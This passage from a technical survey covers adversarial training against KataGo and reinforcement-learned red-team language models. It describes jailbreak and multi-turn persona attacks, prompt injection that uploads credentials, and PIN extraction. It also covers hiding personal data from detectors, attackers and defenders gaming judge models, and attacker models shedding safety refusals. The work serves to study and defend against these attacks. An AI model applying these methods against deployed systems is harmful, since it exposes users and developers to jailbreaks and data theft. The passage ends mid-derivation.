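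Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. The first was a longer training process in which the victim and attacker took turns to train for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the second defence, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A vision transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas a convolutional network combines information from small patches.

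The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each victim, with the undefended KataGo for comparison. The compute column gives the attacker's training compute as a percentage of the victim's.

| Victim | Attack | Compute | Victim's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
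| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, from the last round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, separately trained | 5% | 512 | 81% |
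| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, separately trained | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its input marks the forbidden moves. The attack worked less well as KataGo searched more.

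The compute figure for the vision transformer is misleading because the transformer had little training and the attacker's total includes the compute used to train the original cyclic attacker. Adapting that attacker took less compute than training the transformer.

To compare defences, Tseng and colleagues suggest asking how much an attack costs. They define the victim's robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share $1-p$ of games while using no more search per move than the victim:

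$$C_p(\pi_v) = \min_{\pi}\ \{\,\text{compute}(\pi) : \Pr(\pi \text{ beats } \pi_v) \ge 1-p\,\}$$

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this number, since somebody may find an attack that needs less compute. For a 50% win rate, the compute used to train the victim is always an upper bound, because a second copy of the victim would win half the games.

By this measure the nine rounds gave some protection, but mainly when the victim searched deeply. The separately trained attacker learned to beat the final victim at 256 visits with less compute than the original attacker needed against the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits its win rate stalled at 4%. The defence also seems to have weakened the victim's ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo beats it in 66% of games at equal search.

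Wu suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since a program playing against an identical opponent has little incentive to explore.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that ResTNet, a hybrid of the two network types, cut the cyclic attacker's average success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work. KataGo's retrained network had also resisted the original attacker until that attacker trained against it, so a lower success rate for a known attack is weak evidence that a network will resist new ones.

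Defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but the attacks are hard to produce. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the victims, and every attacker used some version of the ring. A human player would find the differences between versions subtle and the attack no harder to stop, but a victim that had learned to stop one version could still lose to the next.

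## Replacing the game opponent with a language model

In the Go experiments, the attacker played a move, the frozen victim replied, and the rules determined the winner. A red-team language model does much the same with text. *Active Attacks* (2025) treats the attacking model as the agent, its prompt as the action, and the victim and judge together as the environment. *PsychJail* (2026), like most such work, trains only the attacker and keeps the victim and judge frozen.

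| Part | In games | With language models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Frozen policy | Frozen model | Yes |
| State | Positions of bodies or stones | Attack goal and conversation so far | Yes |
| Attacker's action | Joint movement or stone | Prompt | Partly: nearly any string of text is a legal move |
| Result | Win condition in the rules | Judge's verdict | No: the tester has to build the judge |
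| Starting policy | Usually random weights | Pretrained model | No: the attacker starts with skills and habits |
| Task | One game | Many attack goals | No: one attacker has to serve them all |

The reduction from two players to one applies unchanged to a language model, even though a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) used the reduction to attack both players of a simulated football game and GPT-2, a small language model. In the football game, attackers that could see the victim's internal activations did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million. The attack on GPT-2 differed from the game setting because the attacker altered the model's activations directly instead of writing a prompt, which requires access that a developer has but a chat user doesn't.

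### What had to be rebuilt

Language has no built-in score, but for some failures a simple program comes close to providing one. Perez and colleagues searched 100,000 chatbot replies for phone numbers and found them in 3,206. They also searched half a million replies for runs of 13 words copied from the training data and found 1,709 cases. Whether a reply is offensive or dangerous is a matter of judgement, so scores for these failures are less reliable. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a training system that keeps the judge separate, so that a tester can replace it without changing how the attacker learns.

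Some harms don't count as a loss for the victim in any single conversation. Perez and colleagues found that their chatbot spoke offensively about some groups of people much more often than about others. A tester can detect this bias only by comparing many replies.

Avoidable failures are easier to identify in a chatbot than in Go, where it is often hard to show that the victim could have avoided a loss. A chatbot can always refuse a harmful request, so if the judge correctly labels a response harmful, the failure was avoidable. But a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score and is useless, so the tester has to measure helpfulness separately.

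Prompts also have to stay readable. Gleave and colleagues could let their attackers writhe on the ground because the physics simulator limited them to movements a body can make. A language model has no similar limit and can output any string of tokens. Earlier search methods had found nonsense strings that made models misbehave, but Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions that would represent failures real users might encounter. Readable attacks also make it easier to fix the victim model. When the chatbot told an offensive joke, Perez and colleagues could trace the joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times.

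*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains a model to attack an AI agent that uses tools, and penalizes the attacker for writing gibberish. Without the penalty, the attacker often repeated itself until it reached its limit of 1,024 tokens, although prompts of about 70 tokens worked well.

The chess attacker failed because it had no wins to learn from. Starting from a pretrained language model helps with this problem, because the model can already write questions, and some of them work before it is trained to attack. But Perez and colleagues warn that the attacking model's biases make some topics more likely than others, which leaves gaps in the test. Safety training can also interfere, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to write attacks.

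The last change is in the number of goals. A Go attacker only has to win at Go, but a tester may want a red-team model to look for hundreds of different harms. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) includes the goal in the state, alongside the conversation, so that one policy can learn a different behaviour for each goal.

Some goals are much harder than others, so the system in *Reward Integrity* compares attacks only with others that have the same goal. It samples four goals per round and writes twelve attacks for each. Suppose eleven of twelve attacks succeed on an easy goal and one of twelve succeeds on a hard goal. If the system compared all 24 together, every success would get the same advantage of +1. Applying the GRPO formula to each goal separately gives the success on the hard goal about +3.3 and each success on the easy goal about +0.3.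 The attacker then learns most from the rare success instead of drifting towards easy goals.

### The first case: a chatbot with 280 billion parameters

Perez and colleagues attacked Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. As the judge, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher to estimate the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive. Each attack was a single question that opened a conversation.

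They generated the questions in four ways. In zero-shot generation, they had Gopher continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone until they had half a million different ones. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of these (3.7%), although the prompt contained no request for provocative questions.

Few-shot generation added five of these earlier questions to the prompt as examples. The chance of picking a question was proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, so one with $r = 0.9$ was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with $r = 0.1$. Supervised learning trained Gopher to imitate the zero-shot questions that had worked, with only one pass through the data to preserve variety.

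The fourth method, reinforcement learning with A2C, started from the supervised model, which made successes more common from the beginning. The attacker learned from batches of about 16 questions. Only about 45% of batches would include an offensive reply at the zero-shot success rate, compared with about 77% at the supervised model's rate of 8.7%.

The reward for a question was

$$R = -\log(1 - r)$$

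This gives 0.69 for $r = 0.5$, 2.3 for $r = 0.9$ and 4.6 for $r = 0.99$, so the attacker keeps gaining even when the judge is already nearly certain. Text without a question mark got −3, which is lower than any valid question could get.

The total loss also included the KL penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, and the A2C loss was weighted by $1 - \alpha$. Perez and colleagues tried $\alpha$ = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. Dividing the loss by $1-\alpha$ gives roughly the KL-penalised objective from the start of the report, with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The ideal policy for that objective multiplies the initial probability of each question by $(1-r)^{-1/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. For a question with $r = 0.9$, this factor is about 32 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and about 215 at $\alpha = 0.3$. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but the calculation suggests why the results were so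 sensitive to $\alpha$.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 18.9% |
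| People | 11.7% | 35.6% |

With the weakest penalty, the chatbot gave an offensive reply 42.3% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The 42.3% therefore mostly measures how well one kind of question works.

The human questions came from a public dataset in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the trained attacker did slightly better than the workers, with similar variety. The comparison favours the attacker, though, because it had been trained against this chatbot, while the workers had written their questions for others. Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary to match the workers. A much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, reached a 13.4% success rate with few-shot prompting alone, and its questions were more varied than the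 human ones, though 36% of them were themselves offensive. Reinforcement learning did produce much higher success rates at $\alpha = 0.35$ and $0.3$, but the questions became less varied.

The attacker models and people also provoked offensive replies in different ways. More than a third of the questions people wrote were offensive, compared with less than a fifth of the trained attacker's. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. Perez and colleagues conclude that automated red teaming should complement manual testing.

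### One message or a conversation

If the attacker sends only one message, red teaming is a one-step problem. The attacker sees a goal $g$, writes a prompt $x$, and gets a reward for the victim's reply $y$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g),\; y \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

The whole prompt counts as a single action here, and no later situation follows it. This is much simpler than Go, where the benefit of a move may only appear a hundred moves later.

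A conversation brings back the sequential problem. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, treat the conversation so far as the state $s_t$ and the attacker's next message as the action $a_t$. The victim's reply $y_t$ determines the next state, which is simply the longer conversation:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t,\, a_t,\, y_t), \qquad T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \prod_i P_v\left(y_{t,i} \mid s_t,\, a_t,\, y_{t,<i}\right)$$

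The product is the probability that the frozen victim writes this reply, one token after another.

For example, suppose a direct request succeeds 5% of the time, whether or not the attacker has already tried it. A harmless opening question never succeeds, but it raises the success rate of the follow-up to 40%. An attacker that gets two messages and maximises the reward of each one separately will ask directly twice and succeed about 10% of the time. An attacker that maximises the return of the whole conversation will learn to open with the harmless question.

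Belaire and colleagues split their attacker into two levels. The upper level reads the goal and the conversation and picks a guide, such as a persona to adopt, from ten templates. The lower level turns the guide into a message. Both levels learn through PPO, and the upper level learns to estimate how much reward a guide will bring over the rest of the conversation.

The reward is the harmfulness of the victim's reply minus the harmfulness of the attacker's own message, so the attacker does best when an innocent-looking message gets a harmful reply. Harmfulness is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. The method assigns credit to a token by removing it and measuring how much the score changes. It also removes tokens in pairs, because if two words carry the same hostile meaning, removing only one would change the score little. This version trained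 better than one that spread the reward evenly over all tokens.

In Belaire and colleagues' main test, the attacker could send up to 30 messages per request, and one harmful reply counted as a success. The victim was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the requests came from the public benchmark HarmBench. They ran the test in two ways. In one, the victim saw only the latest message, so the conversation was a series of separate attempts at the one-step problem. In the other, it saw the whole conversation, as a real chatbot does.

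The attacker succeeded on 99.9% of requests when the victim received only the latest message and on 97.0% when it received the full conversation. With the same change, the success rate of PAIR, an older method in which a language model revises its prompt after each failure, fell from 93.0% to 52.5%, and that of Rainbow Teaming, another older method, fell from 55.0% to 11.0%. Studies that give the victim only the latest message may therefore make attacks look stronger than they are. The attacker also worked on models it hadn't trained against, including GPT-4o, where it succeeded on 43.5% of requests with the templates and 55.0% when a language model revised them.

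With blank guides, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% to 35%. Belaire and colleagues take this as evidence for splitting the attacker in two. But only the upper level receives the goal directly, and the templates pass it to the lower level, so a blank guide may remove the goal as well as the persona. The reward measures whether a reply is harmful, not whether it answers the original request. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a well-defined harm score, which may not exist for other tasks.

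Long attacks tend to drift from their original goal, so *SEMA* (2026) rewards the attacker for staying on topic. Its attacker writes all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies. The whole list is then a single action, so a multi-message attack becomes a one-step problem again, and a single-prompt attack is a list of length one. This gives the attacker much less to explore, but it can't adapt when the victim refuses.

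The evidence that attacking through a conversation works better than sending a single message is mixed. Perez and colleagues prompted Gopher, without reinforcement learning, to hold whole dialogues with their chatbot, and found that offensive replies generally became more common as the dialogues went on. *David vs. Goliath* compared a trained attacker that could send up to three messages with one that could send only one longer message. On the hardest tasks, the first had a best success rate of 77.4% and the second 73.1%. The single-message attacker wrote short prompts, so its larger allowance can't explain why it did nearly as well. Most of what the attacker learned against that victim fitted into one message, but a conversation probably matters more when the attacker can use the victim's earlier replies against it.

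### Which design choices matter

Most papers change several parts of the method at once, which makes it hard to tell which part helped. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts one at a time. The attacker is a small network, not a language model. It picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a separate language model does the rewriting. The rewriting model must not have had safety training, or it might refuse. All the language models are therefore part of the environment, and the agent has only five actions, fewer than in most board games.

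The victims were four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success if it was similar enough to a reference answer from a model without safety training and contained no words of refusal. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared a sparse reward, which the attacker gets only for replies above the similarity threshold, with a dense reward that rises gradually with similarity. The baseline was the success rate of the original requests, before any rewriting.

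| Victim | Baseline | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The paper's results on dense rewards are mixed, although its abstract names them, along with long episodes, as the main drivers of success. The dense reward did slightly better than the sparse one on the two Llama models, where the confidence intervals overlap. On the other two models, the sparse reward did better by a wider margin, with no overlap. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added safeguard models that filter both prompts and replies, the dense reward did better in every combination.

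They suggest that a sparse reward fails when successes are too rare to learn from, while a dense reward can mislead the attacker when similarity is a poor guide to success. The results with safeguards and the failure of the chess attacker fit this explanation. The baselines don't fit as well, since Qwen3-4B resisted the original requests about as often as the smaller Llama model did, yet different rewards worked better against the two models. But the baseline estimates are very uncertain.

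Episode length had no consistent effect either. Mohammedalamen and colleagues let the attacker rewrite its prompt 5, 10, 25 or 50 times per episode. With longer episodes, the attacker did better against the Llama models, worse against Qwen3-4B, and about the same against Tiny-aya. A longer episode gives the attacker more chances but makes it harder to tell which rewrite was responsible for the result.

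The number of training requests had a more consistent effect. Attackers trained on 20 harmful requests did best against all four victims. Those trained on five did worse, presumably because they learned tricks specific to those requests. Those trained on all 520 available requests also did worse, which suggests that a fixed training budget limits how many goals an attacker can learn to pursue. However, an attacker that chooses among only five actions may reach that limit sooner than one that writes its own text.

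The learning algorithm hardly mattered. PPO did about as well as double deep Q-learning, which developed from the method Littman used for his soccer players. A bonus for crossing the similarity threshold didn't help. Giving the attacker five more types of rewriting, which it could have ignored, made it worse because it had more options to explore in the same amount of training.

These findings come from small models and a crude judge. In the paper's example of a success, the victim answers a request about children and firearms largely with standard safety advice, and a stricter judge might not have counted it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested each part separately and left the interactions between them to future work.

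## What the attacker is rewarded for

In Go the rules decide who has won, but a tester who attacks a language model has to supply a judge that defines what counts as a win. Training then moves the attacker towards whatever the judge labels as a failure by the model, including anything it labels by mistake. This problem appeared to some extent even in Go, where the first successful attack on KataGo exploited the scoring rules.

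### Deciding what counts as a failure

Most red teaming starts with a ready-made judge. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that this skips a step, because developers often can't say in advance how their model will fail. They add that if a classifier can already recognise a failure efficiently, the developer could use it to filter the model's training data or its answers, so red teaming would add little. This objection is weaker when the judge has information a filter wouldn't have, such as the attacker's goal.

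Their own method begins by exploring. The testers sample many of the model's outputs, group similar ones together and draw evenly from each group, so that unusual outputs are well represented. They then establish a measure of failure by having people label the sample and training a classifier on the labels. Only after that do they exploit the model, using PPO to train an attacker whose prompts lead to outputs that the classifier flags. (The reward also includes a bonus for variety.)

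In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues tried to get GPT-3 to state falsehoods. When they read a sample of its statements, they found many that were opinions, or too vague or obscure to call true or false. They therefore added a third label, "neither", and counted only statements that are false by common knowledge as failures. Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements. The two labels matched for 60.5% of the statements, and for 11.7% one label was "true" and the other "false".

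For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on CREAK, a dataset of about 11,500 true and false claims. It correctly labelled about three quarters of test claims that weren't in its training data. The attacker trained against it learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labelled false. A classifier with only two labels must call nonsense true or false, and nothing in this one's training data determined which. The attacker trained with the three-label classifier wrote about American politics, and GPT-3's replies included topics often linked to misinformation. That result is more useful, although a reply on such a topic isn't necessarily false.

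### Classifiers, rubrics and programs

| Judge | What it measures | Signal | How an attacker can earn reward without a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | How likely a response is to belong with examples that people labelled harmful | Dense if the reward is a probability | With text unlike anything in the classifier's training data |
| Graded rubric | How well a response meets written criteria, usually as scored by a language model | Dense, with partial credit | With responses that break a different rule, or that only sound harmful |
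| Program | Whether a response contains a certain string, or whether a certain action took place | Usually sparse: yes or no | Wherever the program's rule differs from what the developer meant |

Perez and colleagues used a reward that rises steeply as their classifier's confidence approaches certainty, so an attacker gains most from its most confident errors.

A rubric can require several things at once. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, introduces a training method called AdvGRPO, in which GPT-4.1 gives the victim's response three marks from 0 to 10. These are for how well it matches the attacker's goal ($a$), how harmful its content is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

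$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

Because $a$ multiplies the rest, a refusal or an off-topic answer scores almost nothing. But harm and detail are added together, so a response that the judge considers perfectly on target and fully detailed scores 0.5 even if its mark for harm is zero.

Rubric judges also give credit for the wrong failure. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes attacks on the safeguards of a financial-services assistant, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the judge. The researchers picked out 274 wins where the judge's explanation suggested that the victim had done something undesirable but unrelated to the attack's goal. One researcher reviewed all 274 by hand and found that the victim hadn't broken the targeted policy in any of them. Because the researchers chose cases that already looked suspicious, we can't use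 this result to estimate how often the judge is wrong. It also doesn't show that the attacker had learned to cause such errors.

A different judge model, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false wins. But on a much larger set of logged responses, it also rejected about a third of the wins Opus had credited. Nobody had reviewed those by hand, so some may have been real failures that Jev missed.

Attackers also learn to exploit programs, which seem safer because they can check a fact, such as whether the victim revealed a PIN. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the victim's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the program counts the Chinese characters as a violation, although no developer who bans emojis means to ban Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases.

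*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, reports a similar case. In early experiments, the attacker's reward came from the detectors in garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The malware detector checked only whether the response contained code, because whether code is malware often depends on who will use it and where. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, and almost any code in the victim's reply earned the full reward. The attacker could also earn reward by copying an example from its own instructions.

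The NVIDIA researchers then switched to rubrics, in which a language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, and found no significant reward hacking. They also trained the attacker on many goals at once, so the rubrics may not be the only reason. They checked for reward hacking by reading samples of the attacks, which could miss tricks subtler than a request for any script at all.

### When most alarms are false

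Even a judge that is right 99% of the time can be wrong about most of the failures it reports. Suppose a victim really fails on 0.5% of attempts. The judge detects 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other responses. Out of 100,000 responses, 500 are failures, and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 responses that aren't failures. The share of flagged cases that are real is therefore

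$$\frac{450}{450 + 995} \approx 31\%$$

The judge flags about 1.4% of cases, nearly three times the true failure rate. If the developer cuts the victim's true failure rate tenfold and the judge stays the same, only about 4% of the flagged cases will be real failures. Error rates like these are realistic. In an experiment with GPT-2, Casper and colleagues trained classifiers that correctly labeled more than 99% of nontoxic sentences and 76% of toxic ones, and less than 1% of the model's sentences were toxic to begin with.

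Training the attacker makes this worse by changing which attacks reach the judge. Suppose the 450 real failures came from 900 attacks that the judge flags half the time, while the 995 false alarms came from attacks that it flags every time. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each attack by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the attack's average reward. With $\beta = 0.25$, this factor is about 7 for the attacks that produce real failures and about 55 for those that produce false alarms. After training, the attacker's measured success rate is much higher, but only about 6% of flagged cases are real, even though the judge hasn't changed.

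The share would stay at 31% if both kinds of attack worked equally often. But false alarms probably work more often, because developers train their models to resist real attacks and not to avoid harmless answers that happen to confuse a judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for this problem. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people check 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

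One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Even if the judge raised a false alarm on only one harmless response in 10,000, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The attack can therefore exploit a judge's errors without learning anything about the judge, and the paper finds that false alarms account for a disproportionate share of its successes. Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, is closer to a trained attacker because it uses the judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. None of the five attacks trains an attacking model, so the paper provides only indirect evidence about attacks that do.

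The paper also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. They would probably do better on a victim's full output, because the subset contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, which excludes most plain refusals. But an attacker gets no reward for plain refusals, so a trained attacker also moves away from them and towards cases that are difficult to judge.

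One correction the paper suggests is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged cases that are real. An ASR of 60% with a precision of 50% becomes 30%. The precision has to be measured on responses to the same attacker at the same stage of training, because a figure from ordinary responses, or from responses to an earlier version of the attacker, may be far too high.

### Ruling out invalid attacks

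Sometimes the judge is right about the outcome but the attack is invalid. *Reward Integrity* includes a task in which the attacker must hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a program that detects such data. The easiest way to fool the detector is to leave the number out or change a digit, so the system gives no reward unless the original number is present.

This validity check can also make mistakes. If it accepts only exact matches, it rejects numbers written with unusual characters or separators, even though that formatting may be what fooled the detector. The researchers compared several checkers on 800 queries. An older checker based on a language model accepted 13.5% of the cases in which the data was missing and rejected 11% of those in which it was present. The best checker wrongly accepted 2.5% and wrongly rejected 3%.

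The same problem arises on a larger scale with GPT-Red, which could win easily by breaking the limits of its threat model. Wallace and colleagues therefore check every submitted attack before letting the victim continue. An invalid attack earns zero reward, even if it would have worked. Programs and language models run the checks, which can cover the attack's length and whether it fits the format of the tool response it replaces. If the attacker replaces an image that the victim needs for its task, the new image must preserve the facts the task requires.

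For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues also reject attacks that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing materially new. Their judge scores how close the victim's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, so without this rule the attacker could supply the harmful text and be rewarded when the victim repeated it.

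AdvGRPO has a related check. In longer conversations, its attacker often starts answering the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the victim to answer it. A program looks for signs of this, such as code blocks and numbered lists, and sets the score for the attacker's prompt to zero when it finds them.

Wallace and colleagues' other rule for jailbreaks rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. This keeps the attacker away from strange text that might cause the judge to err, but it also limits what the test can find, because someone who wants harmful help may be willing to send such text. Wallace and colleagues describe their checks on the threat model as highly effective, based on a qualitative assessment, but don't give an error rate.

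### Why attacker and defender get different rewards

In a zero-sum game, an assistant could defend itself perfectly by refusing everything. GPT-Red's defenders are therefore rewarded for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

The attacker's reward for a prompt injection depends on whether the injection achieves the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. If the attacker were also rewarded whenever the defender failed at the user's task, it could earn reward by filling a web page with noise. An attack can also succeed when the defender completes the user's task. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly answers a question about Apple's accounts but also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials.

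The attacker and defender don't need different rewards when the defender only has to keep a PIN secret or follow a formatting rule, because a program can check which side succeeded. Wallace and colleagues often reward the two sides symmetrically in such tasks.

AdvGRPO handles the problem by mixing harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers. The defender earns $1 - \mathcal{A}$ on harmful requests and $ad/100$ on harmless ones, where $a$ is how well its answer matches the request and $d$ is how detailed the answer is. A defender that refuses everything gets the maximum reward on the harmful half and zero on the harmless half. The defender can also exploit the judge, for example by answering an English request in a script that the judge may score less reliably. A program therefore sets the reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in an answer to an English request are non-Latin.

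With different rewards the game is no longer zero-sum, so the theoretical guarantee for fictitious play no longer applies.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The attacker from NVIDIA gets one of three rewards: −0.2 if its output is too badly formatted to extract an attack from, 0 if the attack is properly formatted but fails, and 1 if it succeeds. Suppose two attacks in a group of eight are badly formatted and the other six fail. Under GRPO, the badly formatted ones get an advantage of about −1.7 and the rest about +0.6, so the attacker learns to use the right format. Once every attack is well formatted, the attacker still has to succeed by chance before it learns anything about attacking.

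This was enough because successes were common from the start. Before training, the attacking model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded about 34% of the time on the kinds of goals used in training, thanks to detailed instructions. The version that scored best in validation reached 85%. On new kinds of goals, that version succeeded only 29% of the time, up from 21% before training, while another version reached 38%. The researchers measured success on the new goals with garak's detectors instead of the rubrics, so the smaller gain could be due to the unfamiliar goals, the different judge or both.

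They also tried rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. This made no substantial difference in the early experiments on single goals, though the version with −0.2 did better in later validation tests. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding 0.2 to every reward has no effect, and the two schemes differ only in whether the reward for a success is 1 or 0.8 higher than the reward for a failed attack.

Successes can be much rarer than this, so AdvGRPO adds rewards that don't depend on the victim. GPT-4.1 also scores the attacker's prompt for whether it stays faithful to the goal, follows the assigned strategy and reads coherently. As in the attack reward, the faithfulness score multiplies the other two, so an attacker can't get much reward by drifting to an easier goal. The prompt score has half the weight of the attack reward. When all the attacks in a group fail, the attacker can still learn which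 prompts were better written and closer to the goal.

AdvGRPO rescales each of the two scores within its group to a standard deviation of about 1, then applies the weights and adds them. Without rescaling, one score could have little effect on the total. For example, if attack rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.4 and prompt scores have one of 0.05, differences in prompt scores would hardly affect the sum.

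Attackers that reason before writing get a third score, for their reasoning. When asked to write an attack, safety-trained models often identify the request as such in their reasoning and decline, so the judge gives a score near zero to reasoning that doesn't commit to the task. One such model, Qwen3.5-9B, had no successes on one benchmark before training. It stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps and eventually succeeded on 79% of the benchmark's goals. The paper's ablation study keeps the extra scores in every version, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

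Partial credit also has a risk, because an attacker may learn to earn only that. The system in *Reward Integrity* can give some credit to an attack that gets past an input filter, even if the model behind the filter then refuses. Without this credit, a blocked message would earn the same reward as one that got through but was refused. The system counts an attack as a success only if the judge's score crosses a strict threshold, so the partial credit guides training without inflating the attack success rate.

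GPT-Red gets much of its guidance within each episode, before the final reward. When it tests a draft, its tool can return the victim's response, the victim's token probabilities and feedback from judges. In one example, it narrows down a secret PIN through repeated queries until it finds the right one.

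## Why trained attackers repeat one attack, and how this is measured

Suppose an attacker has found two attacks, one that works 70% of the time and one that works 60%. Its expected reward is an average over everything it sends, so each use of the second attack lowers the average, and the best policy never uses it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even if training covered every possible text and the reward were perfect, the optimal policy would still produce only the best text. Reinforcement learning looks for the best action, whereas a language model is normally meant to produce varied text.

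If two attacks work equally well, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so there is no reason to drop either one and no reason to keep both. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why training tends to drop one anyway. In their simplified model, the policy picks directly from a fixed set of outcomes. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $A_i$, then

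$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

For example, suppose two attacks always succeed and all others fail, and the attacker uses the first 20% of the time and the second 10%. The average reward is 0.3, so both attacks have an advantage of 0.7. The right-hand side is 0.14 − 0.07, which is positive, so the attacker favours the first attack even more, although it is no better than the second. This effect weakens as failures become rare, because the advantages shrink towards zero. Sinha and colleagues also trained a policy with GRPO on a grid with four equally good regions, and it ended up mostly in one of them despite a bonus for acting randomly.

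### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty changes the objective, so the best policy is no longer a single attack. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the new optimum in a few steps. The attacker chooses probabilities $\pi(x)$ that sum to one and maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

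$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

So $\log \pi(x)$ equals $\log \pi_0(x) + R(x)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every $x$. Taking exponentials gives the formula from the start of the report:

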